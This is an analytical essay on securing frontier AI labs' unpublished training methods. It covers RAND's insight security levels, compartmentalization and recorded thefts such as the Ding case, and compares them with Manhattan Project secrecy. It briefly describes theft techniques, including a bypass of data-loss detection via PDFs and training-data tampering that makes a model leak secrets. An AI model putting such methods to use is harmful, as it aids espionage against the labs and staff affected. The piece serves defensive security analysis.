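Five of the six new methods are drawing secrets out of someone in conversation, learning from former employees, spying on a workplace from outside, spying on it from within, and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder. They work because an insight can be small enough to see, hear or remember, so they matter less for weights, which are too large for that. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

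The workshop participants consistently named human intelligence as the most important threat. They used the term both for a foreign service recruiting or planting an employee and for an employee saying too much at a conference or party without noticing, perhaps to someone who came to listen. Exploiting careless talk takes a spy very little effort, and technical controls alone can't prevent it.

The specialists also rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, the weakest class of attacker, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking staff and learning from former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this mostly to mistakes by defenders. They repeat the weights study's finding that more than 11% of reported American data breaches involved the organization accidentally disclosing the data.

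A state can certainly do what an amateur can, which counts against the claim that secrecy keeps a method from weaker states. But a feasible method is usually only one of several steps that a real operation requires. For example, someone with a stolen password may still not know which of a thousand documents matters.

A lack of money is also unlikely to stop some of the states that Aschenbrenner worried about. RAND cites a 2015 BBC report, based on a defector's account, which implies that North Korea spent $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. That is 40 to 80 times the largest budget of an OC4 operation. The figure is only an allegation, but it suggests that a lack of chips and engineers would limit North Korea's benefit from stolen secrets more than a lack of hackers would.

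Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, among other evidence, a 2016 experiment that measured how often testers could capture sensitive information by reading over people's shoulders. The testers succeeded in 91% of attempts at 46 companies in eight countries, and 49% of attempts took under 15 minutes. The experiment covered sensitive information in general, not AI research, so it shows that ordinary offices are easy to spy on but not how often a spy would obtain a training method.

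The list leaves out reading published papers because the team counts only unauthorized ways of obtaining an insight. A lab that stops publishing therefore remains exposed to all 44 methods, though it may slightly reduce its exposure to one or two. The team includes drafts of conference talks and papers among the poorly guarded copies that thieves look for, and a lab that publishes less will have fewer such drafts. Its researchers may also discuss their work with strangers less often if they stop attending conferences.

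### What makes an insight hard to guard

How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many people need it, the medium it is in, and how much outsiders can observe. Small ideas are harder to protect than large ones, and the attention mechanism shows that a lab's best ideas can be small.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the risk of theft or leakage generally rises with the number of employees and contractors who work with an insight. This agrees with the reader term in the formula, but they don't say how fast the risk rises, so a lab can't use this to work out whether cutting an access list from 1,000 people to 50 would halve the danger or nearly remove it.

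Under the rule, a lab may also find it hardest to restrict the insights it would most like to keep secret. Insights about the main training run have historically produced large and lasting gains, but they often have to be shared widely because whole research teams need to apply them and try variations.

RAND had noticed the same difficulty with a model's architecture, the structure developers choose before training. The architecture is far smaller than the weights, and more people need to know it, including the researchers who improve the model and the engineers who make it run efficiently. Few employees need to read the weights directly, so a lab can give the rest an interface that lets them use the model but not copy the weights.

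The medium an insight is stored in determines how it can be stolen. Most insights are stored in several media at once, so locking the code repository, for example, blocks only one route. The team therefore described what a whole organization would need, rather than matching particular defences to particular kinds of insight.

The last property, observability, matters most to a lab that withholds papers. Outsiders may be able to infer part of a new model's architecture from its answers, response times or published benchmark results.

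### The five insight security levels

RAND has five cumulative levels of protection for insights, called insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). A lab at ISL3 also has all the measures in ISL1 and ISL2, and the measures RAND recommended for weights at the same level. The counts below cover only the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added or substantially changed for insights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | New measures | Main additions |
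|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateur | 4 | Monitoring of laptops and networks, private test versions of models |
| ISL2 | Professional hacker making a moderate effort | 18 | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices, security training, formal exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 37 | Formal compartments with codewords, sensitivity labels, staff screening, no personal devices |
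| ISL4 | Ordinary state operation | 39 | Separately encrypted compartments, networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, travel rules, publication review |
| ISL5 | A leading state's top priority | 10 | Staff confined to one compartment, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site |

The number of measures at each level is a poor guide to the burden. ISL5 adds only ten, but they would change where people live and whom a company can hire. ISL1 and ISL2 add little burden and resemble good practice in any technology company. Staff would begin to notice the restrictions at ISL3, though defence contractors already work under similar ones. ISL4 and ISL5 would require a different way of running a research organization, and a company might not manage either without government help.

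The protection described in the definitions becomes less certain as the attackers get stronger. At each of the first four levels, a lab can "likely thwart" that level's class of attacker, or most of that attacker's operations. At ISL5, a lab could only plausibly be said to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states. A stronger claim would be hard to believe, given what such a state can spend.

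The specialists largely agreed about the two lowest levels, the danger from insiders and the need for compartments, but they disagreed about physical security. Some people from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against a state. Intelligence officers may know about attacks that others haven't seen, or people may tend to recommend the precautions they are used to. The published material doesn't show which explanation is right.

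The panelists argued even more about productivity. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, those who wanted strict measures mostly accepted that these would hurt productivity, and those who objected to the lost productivity mostly accepted that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the loss, and a panel with only one AI researcher was poorly placed to settle that.

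### Where publication fits

Need-to-know sharing starts at ISL2. Publication review first appears at ISL4, as one of 39 new measures. It is grouped with personnel rules on foreign travel, personal relationships and compulsory holidays, during which a stand-in may notice misconduct. The review requires a company to check papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work, but it doesn't ban publishing.

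A measure's level indicates the attacker against whom RAND thinks a lab needs it, and the team did not rank measures by importance within a level. The order therefore doesn't show that the specialists thought papers mattered less than gossip between teams. The lower levels also rest on the assumption that a lab won't publish what it is trying to hide. At ISL1 staff sign confidentiality agreements that cover insights, at ISL2 they may not send sensitive insights over insecure channels, and at ISL3 the company labels documents by sensitivity. Restricting a method to staff who need to know it would be pointless if the lab also described it in a journal. The review at ISL4 would mainly catch accidental clues in papers about other subjects.

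The more cautious inference is that withholding publication is necessary to protect an insight but does not by itself stop any of the five classes of attacker. This is consistent with the model of readers and copies.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately take no position on which insights a lab should keep secret. They consider it highly contested whether the world is better off when general improvements to AI spread widely or stay under control. To decide, a lab would have to weigh how much harm the insight could do, how likely others are to find it independently, what its competitors are doing, and how fast it wants AI to advance. Their scale covers only what a lab would need to do if it wanted to keep a given insight from a given attacker, so it doesn't prove that withholding papers is right or wrong.

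A lab that has stopped publishing but remains at a low security level, such as ISL2, can expect to resist most opportunistic professional hackers. ISL2 does not cover insiders, who belong to the next class of attacker. RAND similarly called insiders one of the biggest remaining risks at the second level of its scale for securing model weights. If a foreign service recruited a knowledgeable employee at such a lab, its main obstacle would be whatever limits managers had placed on what that employee could see.

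At ISL3 the lab has a real chance of stopping a disgruntled employee or a criminal gang, but the level isn't designed to stop an ordinary state operation. Compartments, monitoring and staff screening might still defeat one such operation, but the state could try repeatedly. RAND assumes that a leading state can run more than 100 ordinary operations a year. That looks reasonable given the *Washington Post* count it cites of 231 offensive cyber operations by American spy agencies in 2011, although some of those may have been much smaller.

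A lab that stops publishing at ISL2 or ISL3 therefore keeps its methods from people who only read published work, and from states that can't or won't make the effort to steal them. It can't be sure of keeping them from a capable intelligence service that tries. The defenders' reply is much stronger at ISL3, where security makes each theft slower and less complete. At ISL2, withholding publication mostly forces a spy to recruit an insider or get a password, and the specialists thought attackers far weaker than a state could do both.

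A company can stop publishing in a day, but some ISL4 measures, such as shielded buildings and staff screening programmes, need long preparation, and the facilities required at ISL5 can take years. Withholding publication could be a defensible way to protect secrets while the building work goes on, but only for insights that will still be valuable when it is finished.

### What compartments would change

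Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central organizing principle for protecting insights. A lab might separate the design of new architectures from the processing of training data, or existing capabilities from plans for future research. They let each company decide where to draw the boundaries.

They illustrate the idea with an invented company where one team has found a training recipe that reaches a given level of capability with much less computation than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, is deciding which data to collect next, so she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data.

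With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen saves a copy on her laptop. A thief who takes over any one of those accounts can get the recipe. At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs the exchange, but Dr. Chen can still read all of the other team's files, and so can anyone who steals any employee's login. At ISL2, she can't open those files. She asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary containing only what she needs. A thief who takes over her account gets only that summary and her own team's work.

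From ISL3 upwards, the company doesn't rely on courtesy alone to enforce this boundary. The summary passes through a logged channel between two codenamed compartments, and the system raises an alert because no such transfer has happened before. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique marker that would identify it if it leaked. Each compartment also has its own encryption keys, so a spy who controlled every server in her compartment would learn nothing more about the recipe. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her request, and staff carry the summary between two isolated buildings, with two people always present.

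In this example, a lab gains a lot by moving from ISL1 to ISL2, and the only burden is a short conversation between managers. But the invented thief always targets Dr. Chen, who never needed the recipe. A real spy would look for someone on the team that wrote it. At ISL2, that person could hand over the whole recipe. At ISL3, the company would be more likely to notice unusual copying, and at ISL4, nobody could open the most sensitive files alone. Whoever wrote the recipe would still remember it at any of these levels, so compartments work best when none contains a complete method.

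The benefit would be greatest at ISL5, where the spy has to mount a separate operation against each compartment. Of the five levels, ISL5 comes closest to the independent attempts assumed in the earlier calculation.

The evidence for compartments is therefore strong agreement among specialists and an argument that is easy to follow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't compare labs with and without compartments, or estimate how many thefts compartments would prevent. The specialists' agreement still carries some weight, since they disagreed about much else.

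A lab's own AI tools could undo some of the protection that compartments provide. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may suggest code from one compartment to a user in another. In the earlier model, it counts as a reader with access to everything, and a thief who gained access to it might not need to recruit anyone. ISL4 would bar staff who handle sensitive insights from using assistants that send data to outside companies, but that rule doesn't cover an assistant that runs inside the lab, so the lab would also have to limit what the assistant can read.

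### How secure the labs are

In *Security*, a conference talk given in May on protecting data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were just completing the second of RAND's security levels and moving towards a solid third. She said a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of the fourth, while some labs were well below the rest. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American labs to be able to adopt the highest level within three years.

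She said that no lab publicly stated its level and that this was her own estimate. She knows the field, but her task force is trying to persuade companies and governments to spend more on security, which gives her a reason to stress the shortfall. Her estimate is still less gloomy than Andreessen's description, "swiss cheese". A lab at the third level should be able to stop a criminal syndicate, and a cleaner with a USB device would be a fairly ordinary threat for it to face.

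She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines and laptops, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate. RAND requires a lab to hold weights only on servers from the second security level up, so a lab where this happened had not fully met that level, however good the rest of its security was.

Thiergart's estimate used the scale for weights, because the scale for insights did not yet exist. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company that expects spies to go after its weights might reasonably protect them at the fourth level and its insights only at the second. A company's insight level can't be higher than its weight level, because each insight level includes the weight measures of the same number. So if Thiergart was right about weights, her figures are upper limits for insights, and the typical lab in mid-2025 was at ISL3 at best.

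It is plausible that some labs guarded their weights much better than their methods. In describing an invented company, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues label ISL1, the level at which any employee can read any team's files, as current best practice. They also write that most frontier developers might already have the lower-level measures, and that even informal need-to-know sharing would be a meaningful departure from the open culture at many organizations. They don't rate any particular lab. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets.

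Thiergart agreed that algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than weights. She added that a spy who knows how a company trains its models can sabotage those models more effectively, a danger the argument about copying leaves out. Even a state that can't train a frontier model could therefore use a stolen method.

She disagreed with some of the measures in RAND's upper security levels. She thought the extreme compartmentalization common in secret American programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Government clearances take too long, and a very high proportion of the labs' technical staff are not American citizens and may be impossible to replace. ISL5 calls for a single national clearance system, or an equivalent check, for access to the most sensitive insights. If she is right about the workforce, no frontier lab could adopt that measure as written without losing many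 of the people who produce those insights. Her task force hopes to adapt government methods and to invent new ones where those won't work.

Her estimate is now more than a year old, and labs may have improved since. Their progress probably depends on when they started. A company that was planning shielded facilities and staff screening by early 2025 could be well on the way to the fourth level by late 2026, while one that began after RAND published its scale for insights would have had less than three months. Thiergart thought the work had begun about three years late, though she still expected that labs could make attacks much more expensive. Defenders of secrecy say it has the same benefit, but she was arguing for stronger security and did not discuss whether labs should publish.

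## Recorded thefts, leaks and breaches at AI companies

RAND's specialists rated how easily a spy could steal from an AI lab. A few court files and news reports describe cases where someone did take secrets from an AI company, and for each we can ask whether it helped that the company had never published them. The best documented case is from Google, where software engineer Linwei Ding copied files for about a year while planning a career in China.

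### The Ding case

Google hired Ding in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*. The files described the custom chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to join thousands of processors into a supercomputer for training and running large models. The files did not contain model weights or training recipes, but the know-how in them also makes AI cheaper to build, and Google had not published it.

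Other reported totals differ because people count different things. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors spoke at trial of more than 500 confidential files. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives more than 2,000 pages. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the legal argument centered on 105 documents.

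The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced the original indictment in March 2024. Prosecutors said that Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. This got the material past the software that Google used to catch documents leaving the company. He did not have to break into anything, because his job already gave him access.

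Within weeks of the first uploads, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer at Rongshu, an early-stage Chinese company. In 2023 he founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. A document he circulated that November included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) describes him pitching his company to investors on stage in Beijing the same month, while he was still employed by Google. Prosecutors also said that an intern had used Ding's Google badge while he was away to make it seem he was at the office.

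According to the indictment, Google noticed in December 2023 that Ding had uploaded more files while in China. He told a company investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google did not search its records and find the earlier uploads until the end of the month, after it heard about the Beijing pitch. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* dates the first upload to 21 May 2022, so the evidence had been in Google's logs for about 19 months.

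In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. In June Judge Vince Chhabria refused him a new trial, writing of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

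The timing of the thefts led Judge Chhabria to acquit Ding of economic espionage. Prosecutors could show that Ding sought work with Chinese state bodies and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023, but the thefts they had charged ended that spring. Chhabria told them at a June hearing that they had never linked the two, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. In his August order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government. The judge thought Ding had by then, at most, formed a wish "to make money off the Chinese government".

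On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, above the recommended range of zero to six months. The sentence also included two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, the Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction.

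On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the department accused Zhisuan of having taken part in the theft "or benefitted from" it. That wording leaves open whether the files helped anyone. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that stolen secrets had contributed to the country's AI. MiraclePlus denied having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

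Not publishing clearly made a legal difference. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. If Google had described its systems fully in a paper, prosecutors could not have charged Ding for taking that paper to Beijing. Withholding publication thus gives a lab legal protection, but mainly against people whom American police can arrest, and much less against an intelligence officer in China.

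The practical effect of Ding's theft is harder to judge. His lawyers argued that a wide circle of Google employees and contractors could read many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury did not accept this as a defence, but it suggests that many people had access to the files, and keeping them unpublished did not stop one of those people from taking them. However, nobody proved that the files reached a company that used them. Ding's lawyer told the jury that for months his client "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), and his start-up, Zhisuan, is now defunct. As far as the trial showed, the theft reached only Ding and Zhisuan, whereas a published paper would have reached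 every Chinese company with the engineers to apply it.

### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, in an article that The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The article's two unnamed sources said the hacker learned about the design of OpenAI's technology but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models.

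OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer information and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach about 15 months later, and the newspaper did not report how long the hacker had access. No state was shown to be involved, but the view that the hacker acted privately rests on the company's own belief. A competent intelligence service would try to look like a private individual, and OpenAI had not asked the FBI, the agency best placed to tell the difference.

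The timing of the forum breach supports the critics of withheld publication. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, architecture and training method, citing competition and safety. Academics who read the report learned almost nothing about how OpenAI had built the model, while someone who had broken into the forum could read OpenAI's engineers discussing the company's designs.

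The value of what the hacker learned is uncertain. Staff discussing a method usually assume that their colleagues know the rest of it, so an outsider gets only fragments. Nobody has said which designs the hacker read about or whether he could use them. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the newspaper in 2024 that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society, though it might speed up a bad actor later. A defender of secrecy could still argue that it is better for one intruder to have fragments than for readers worldwide to have the full account.

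### Departing employees

Ding's case fits an older pattern in Silicon Valley of engineers copying files before moving to another job. Anthony Levandowski, a former Uber executive, was sentenced to 18 months in prison for taking secrets from Google's self-driving car programme, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump later pardoned him. Peter Kim, an engineer at the chip company Broadcom, was sentenced to eight months after he copied trade secrets before leaving and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up, according to the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Unlike in Kim's case, prosecutors never showed that Ding used the stolen material in a new job.

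AI labs make similar accusations against one another. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying secrets about its Grok chatbot before taking a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain xAI's methods, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's first complaint against OpenAI because it had not tied OpenAI itself to any wrongdoing, but let xAI file a revised one.

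None of these cases involved a state, and in all of them the company had withheld the material from publication. They are evidence about p, the rate at which a person who knows a secret passes it on. Nobody had to recruit these people as agents. They wanted a better job or a company of their own. A foreign intelligence service that can arrange either has an easier task than one that has to persuade an engineer to betray his country.

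### Suppliers and accidents

Suppliers also hold copies of a lab's data. In November 2025 an intruder took the names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers from Mixpanel, a company that analysed web traffic for OpenAI. The theft embarrassed OpenAI, but the data would not help anyone build a model.

A breach in spring 2026 may have exposed more about labs' methods. Mercor, a start-up that recruits specialists to write and grade training material for several leading labs, said that a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many companies use to connect to AI models, had exposed it to attackers. Wired reported in April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. Attackers could learn a good deal about how a lab trains its models from what it asks these specialists to write, which labs don't publish. If attackers obtained that material, they got it from a company that several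 labs shared, where one lab's own precautions protect it least.

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. An update included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the code, roughly half a million lines. The company blamed human error in packaging. Programmers found the file within hours and spread copies that Anthropic could not recall. The leak exposed the program that surrounds the model, not the weights or the training methods. For that code, the accident had the same effect as publication, because any state or academic could get a copy immediately.

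### Is there a confirmed state theft?

As far as the public record shows, no court, government or company has established that a state's spies took unpublished methods from a frontier lab. Some events that people cite as examples involved the use of a company's AI product rather than a breach of its lab. In November 2025, Anthropic said that Chinese hackers had used its AI to attack other organizations, a claim China rejected, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). The "industrial-scale" theft in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) was distillation, which needs only customer access.

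The closest thing to inside testimony is the opinion of Jacob Coxon, who worked for three years on the main stage of model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. On a podcast that October, he said China already had spies at both companies and that he was "90% sure" of it, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

Coxon offered no evidence and named nobody. He said that staff talked about the subject, sometimes as a joke, and he warned against a witch hunt, as Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) reported. He also admitted that he was not a specialist in security procedures. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. His worry is understandable, since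 the claim casts suspicion on thousands of Chinese colleagues who cannot disprove it. The claim also supports Coxon's argument that the American labs should slow down, because they lose less by slowing if China can take their advances whenever it likes.

Coxon's claim may still be true, and it is less dramatic than it sounds. If each person in a company of 3,000 had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of working for a foreign service, the chance of at least one spy would be 95%. But that spy might work in sales. Whether he could reach a training method would depend on who is allowed to read it, which Coxon's figure doesn't account for.

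### Why the record is so thin

Two biases shape the list of known cases. First, RAND's experts said that most of the state attacks they knew of had stayed hidden, and a victim that notices a theft may prefer to say nothing, as OpenAI did. Second, inexperienced labs may not notice a theft at all. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, described many labs as relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage.

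The lack of publicly known thefts by spies is weak evidence that none have happened. If spies have succeeded n times, and each theft independently had a chance d of becoming public by now, the chance that none has is (1 − d)^n.

| Chance that any one theft has become public | 1 theft | 5 thefts | 20 thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | under 0.001% |

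If thefts nearly always stay hidden, we would expect a clean record even after five of them. A clean record does count against some claims, such as Andreessen's picture of nightly downloads. That picture implies hundreds of thefts a year, which would probably have left some public trace even if only 5% were discovered, unless they all came through a single undetected break-in.

Second, prosecutors catch careless insiders. Ding stored the stolen files in a Google account, then advertised his new business on stage. A trained agent would have done neither, so the 19 months Google took to find him are probably a poor guide to how long a careful spy would last. Courts also need files and logs, so nearly all the prosecuted cases involve copying. Nobody stands trial for a conference conversation that left no record, so a lab that learned only from court cases would monitor uploads but overlook loose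 talk, which the specialists thought was among the worst dangers.

Politics may also affect which cases prosecutors bring. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that they would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If he was right, the record overstates China's share of insider theft.

### What the labs have done about readers and copies

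OpenAI has gone beyond withholding papers. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had adopted "information tenting", which limits each sensitive project to named employees. Staff working on o1, its first reasoning model, had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office. OpenAI also kept some technology on computers cut off from other networks, required fingerprints to enter certain rooms, and blocked internet connections unless somebody had approved them. In 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board.

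In the model, tents reduce the number of readers, and isolated computers reduce the number of copies and make each one harder to breach. Tents should also limit the damage from another intrusion like the one in 2023, if employees keep tented subjects off the general forum. OpenAI has not published how many people are in a typical tent, so outsiders can't tell whether the number is closer to the 50 readers or the 1,000 in the earlier example.

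Anthropic published more about its rules, which mostly concerned weights. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, it adopted a stricter security standard with more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and a cap on how fast data can leave its systems. The cap slows the theft of weights but does not protect a method short enough to send in an email.

Anthropic also openly stated that the standard excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning people with standing access to the systems that handle weights, and states that target Anthropic specifically, for example by recruiting its staff. These exclusions include much of what a foreign service would likely try. The standard was also not mainly meant to stop an employee who, like Ding, takes documents rather than weights.

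OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024 for what it called leaking, after he had sent its board a memo saying that security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He argued that the dismissal was political, and the company denied that his security concerns had led to it. Early in 2026, according to Wired, OpenAI dismissed an employee who had used confidential information to bet on prediction markets. That case shows that at least one insider was willing to profit from confidential information, though it did not involve espionage.

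Screening staff before they start is more difficult. Coxon said that the labs run no background checks. If so, they fall short of what RAND asks for at ISL3. Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to reject applicants because of their nationality. A blanket ban would also be ruinous, because researchers from China make up 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States, according to a count by the think tank MacroPolo cited by Antena 3. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the New York Times in 2024 that the company needed the best minds and that this "comes with some risks". A lab can look into an individual's debts, contacts and second jobs, and a check on second jobs might have exposed Ding a year earlier.

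## The atomic bomb project as a historical test

Outsiders rarely learn what a thief does with a secret stolen from an AI company. Historians know much more about the secrets stolen from the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its physicists had stopped publishing, but Soviet spies got in anyway, and documents released in Russia since the 1990s show how Soviet scientists used what the spies sent. Germany, as far as anyone knows, had no comparable source inside. This allows a rough comparison between a rival with spies in the project and one without.

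### The physicists' agreement

The secrecy began with Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist whose example influenced Amodei. From 1933 Szilard worried about nuclear chain reactions, in which each atom that breaks up sets off others. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his campaign from letters and interviews. In 1935 Szilard suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found the idea of secret science alien. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he had in mind at the time.

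In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that uranium atoms could split. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons, the particles that cause further splits. He wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, that physicists might need to avoid publishing such results. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar experiments at Columbia University, dismissed the idea with "Nuts!", but in March he agreed to delay the Columbia papers after Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him.

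Szilard's group proposed that authors send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Prominent British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

Joliot refused to join the secrecy pact in early April. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team didn't believe that everyone would keep the pact. If others published first, the team might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. Szilard had argued that a silent group would have the advantage, since it could read other people's results without revealing its own. That argument applies better to a company that earns money from products than to an academic laboratory whose funding depended on publishing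 first.

On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Many physicists now took chain reactions seriously, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Weart credits the paper with prompting official research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. This is good evidence that publication can help a rival get started, though the warnings might have come soon anyway. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a historical study of reactions to the discovery, it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer.

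American physicists came to accept secrecy during 1940. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. This made carbon promising for a reactor, which needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement and Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually persuaded him to keep it secret. At Princeton, Louis Turner held back a paper in which he had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb, by predicting that reactors would produce a new element, later named plutonium.

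In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of Turner's process because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. After this drew protests, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin got journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists, which decided, without government involvement, what to withhold. It helped that nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office.

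The halt on publication came too late to hide the method for calculating how much uranium a bomb would need, so keeping the result secret gave little protection. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, refugee physicists in Britain, worked out in a secret memorandum that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. They built on a paper that Peierls had already published. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, said that the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used the same paper to reach a figure of ten kilograms.

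### Flerov's letter

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly building a bomb. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he wrote to Stalin to recommend that Soviet physicists resume their research and build one too.

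Flerov had also noticed that no American responded when he and Konstantin Petrzhak announced in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Igor Golovin, who later worked for the head of the Soviet project, called this lack of response "one of the foundations which convinced the Soviets" that America was developing a bomb. His remark comes third-hand, from a blog post by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books that quotes a book by the American physicist Herbert York.

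The letter was probably one prompt among several. Soviet intelligence had obtained a British report on the bomb by October 1941, and Holloway links the order Stalin signed in September 1942, which started a small research project, to separate intelligence about German work. Flerov's inference still shows a weakness in withholding publication, because anyone who knew the subject and could read the journals could have made it. The gap was easy to see because Breit's committee had removed papers from a field that had recently been full of them. An AI lab that stops publishing on one promising method but publishes on everything else may draw the same kind of attention, whereas a lab that publishes almost nothing leaves fewer clues about where to look. In either case, the reader learns that something is there but still lacks the method, just as Flerov could not have worked out the carbon figure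 from its absence.

### What the spies passed on

The British report came from the MAUD committee, a group of physicists who judged in July 1941 that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb. Moscow had a copy about three months later. Soviet approaches to scientists in America went badly at first. According to the historian John Earl Haynes, in another Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, Moscow's knowledge of the Manhattan Project came mainly from Britain for a couple of years, because the two allies had partly merged their programmes. During that time, American secrets were no safer than Britain's.

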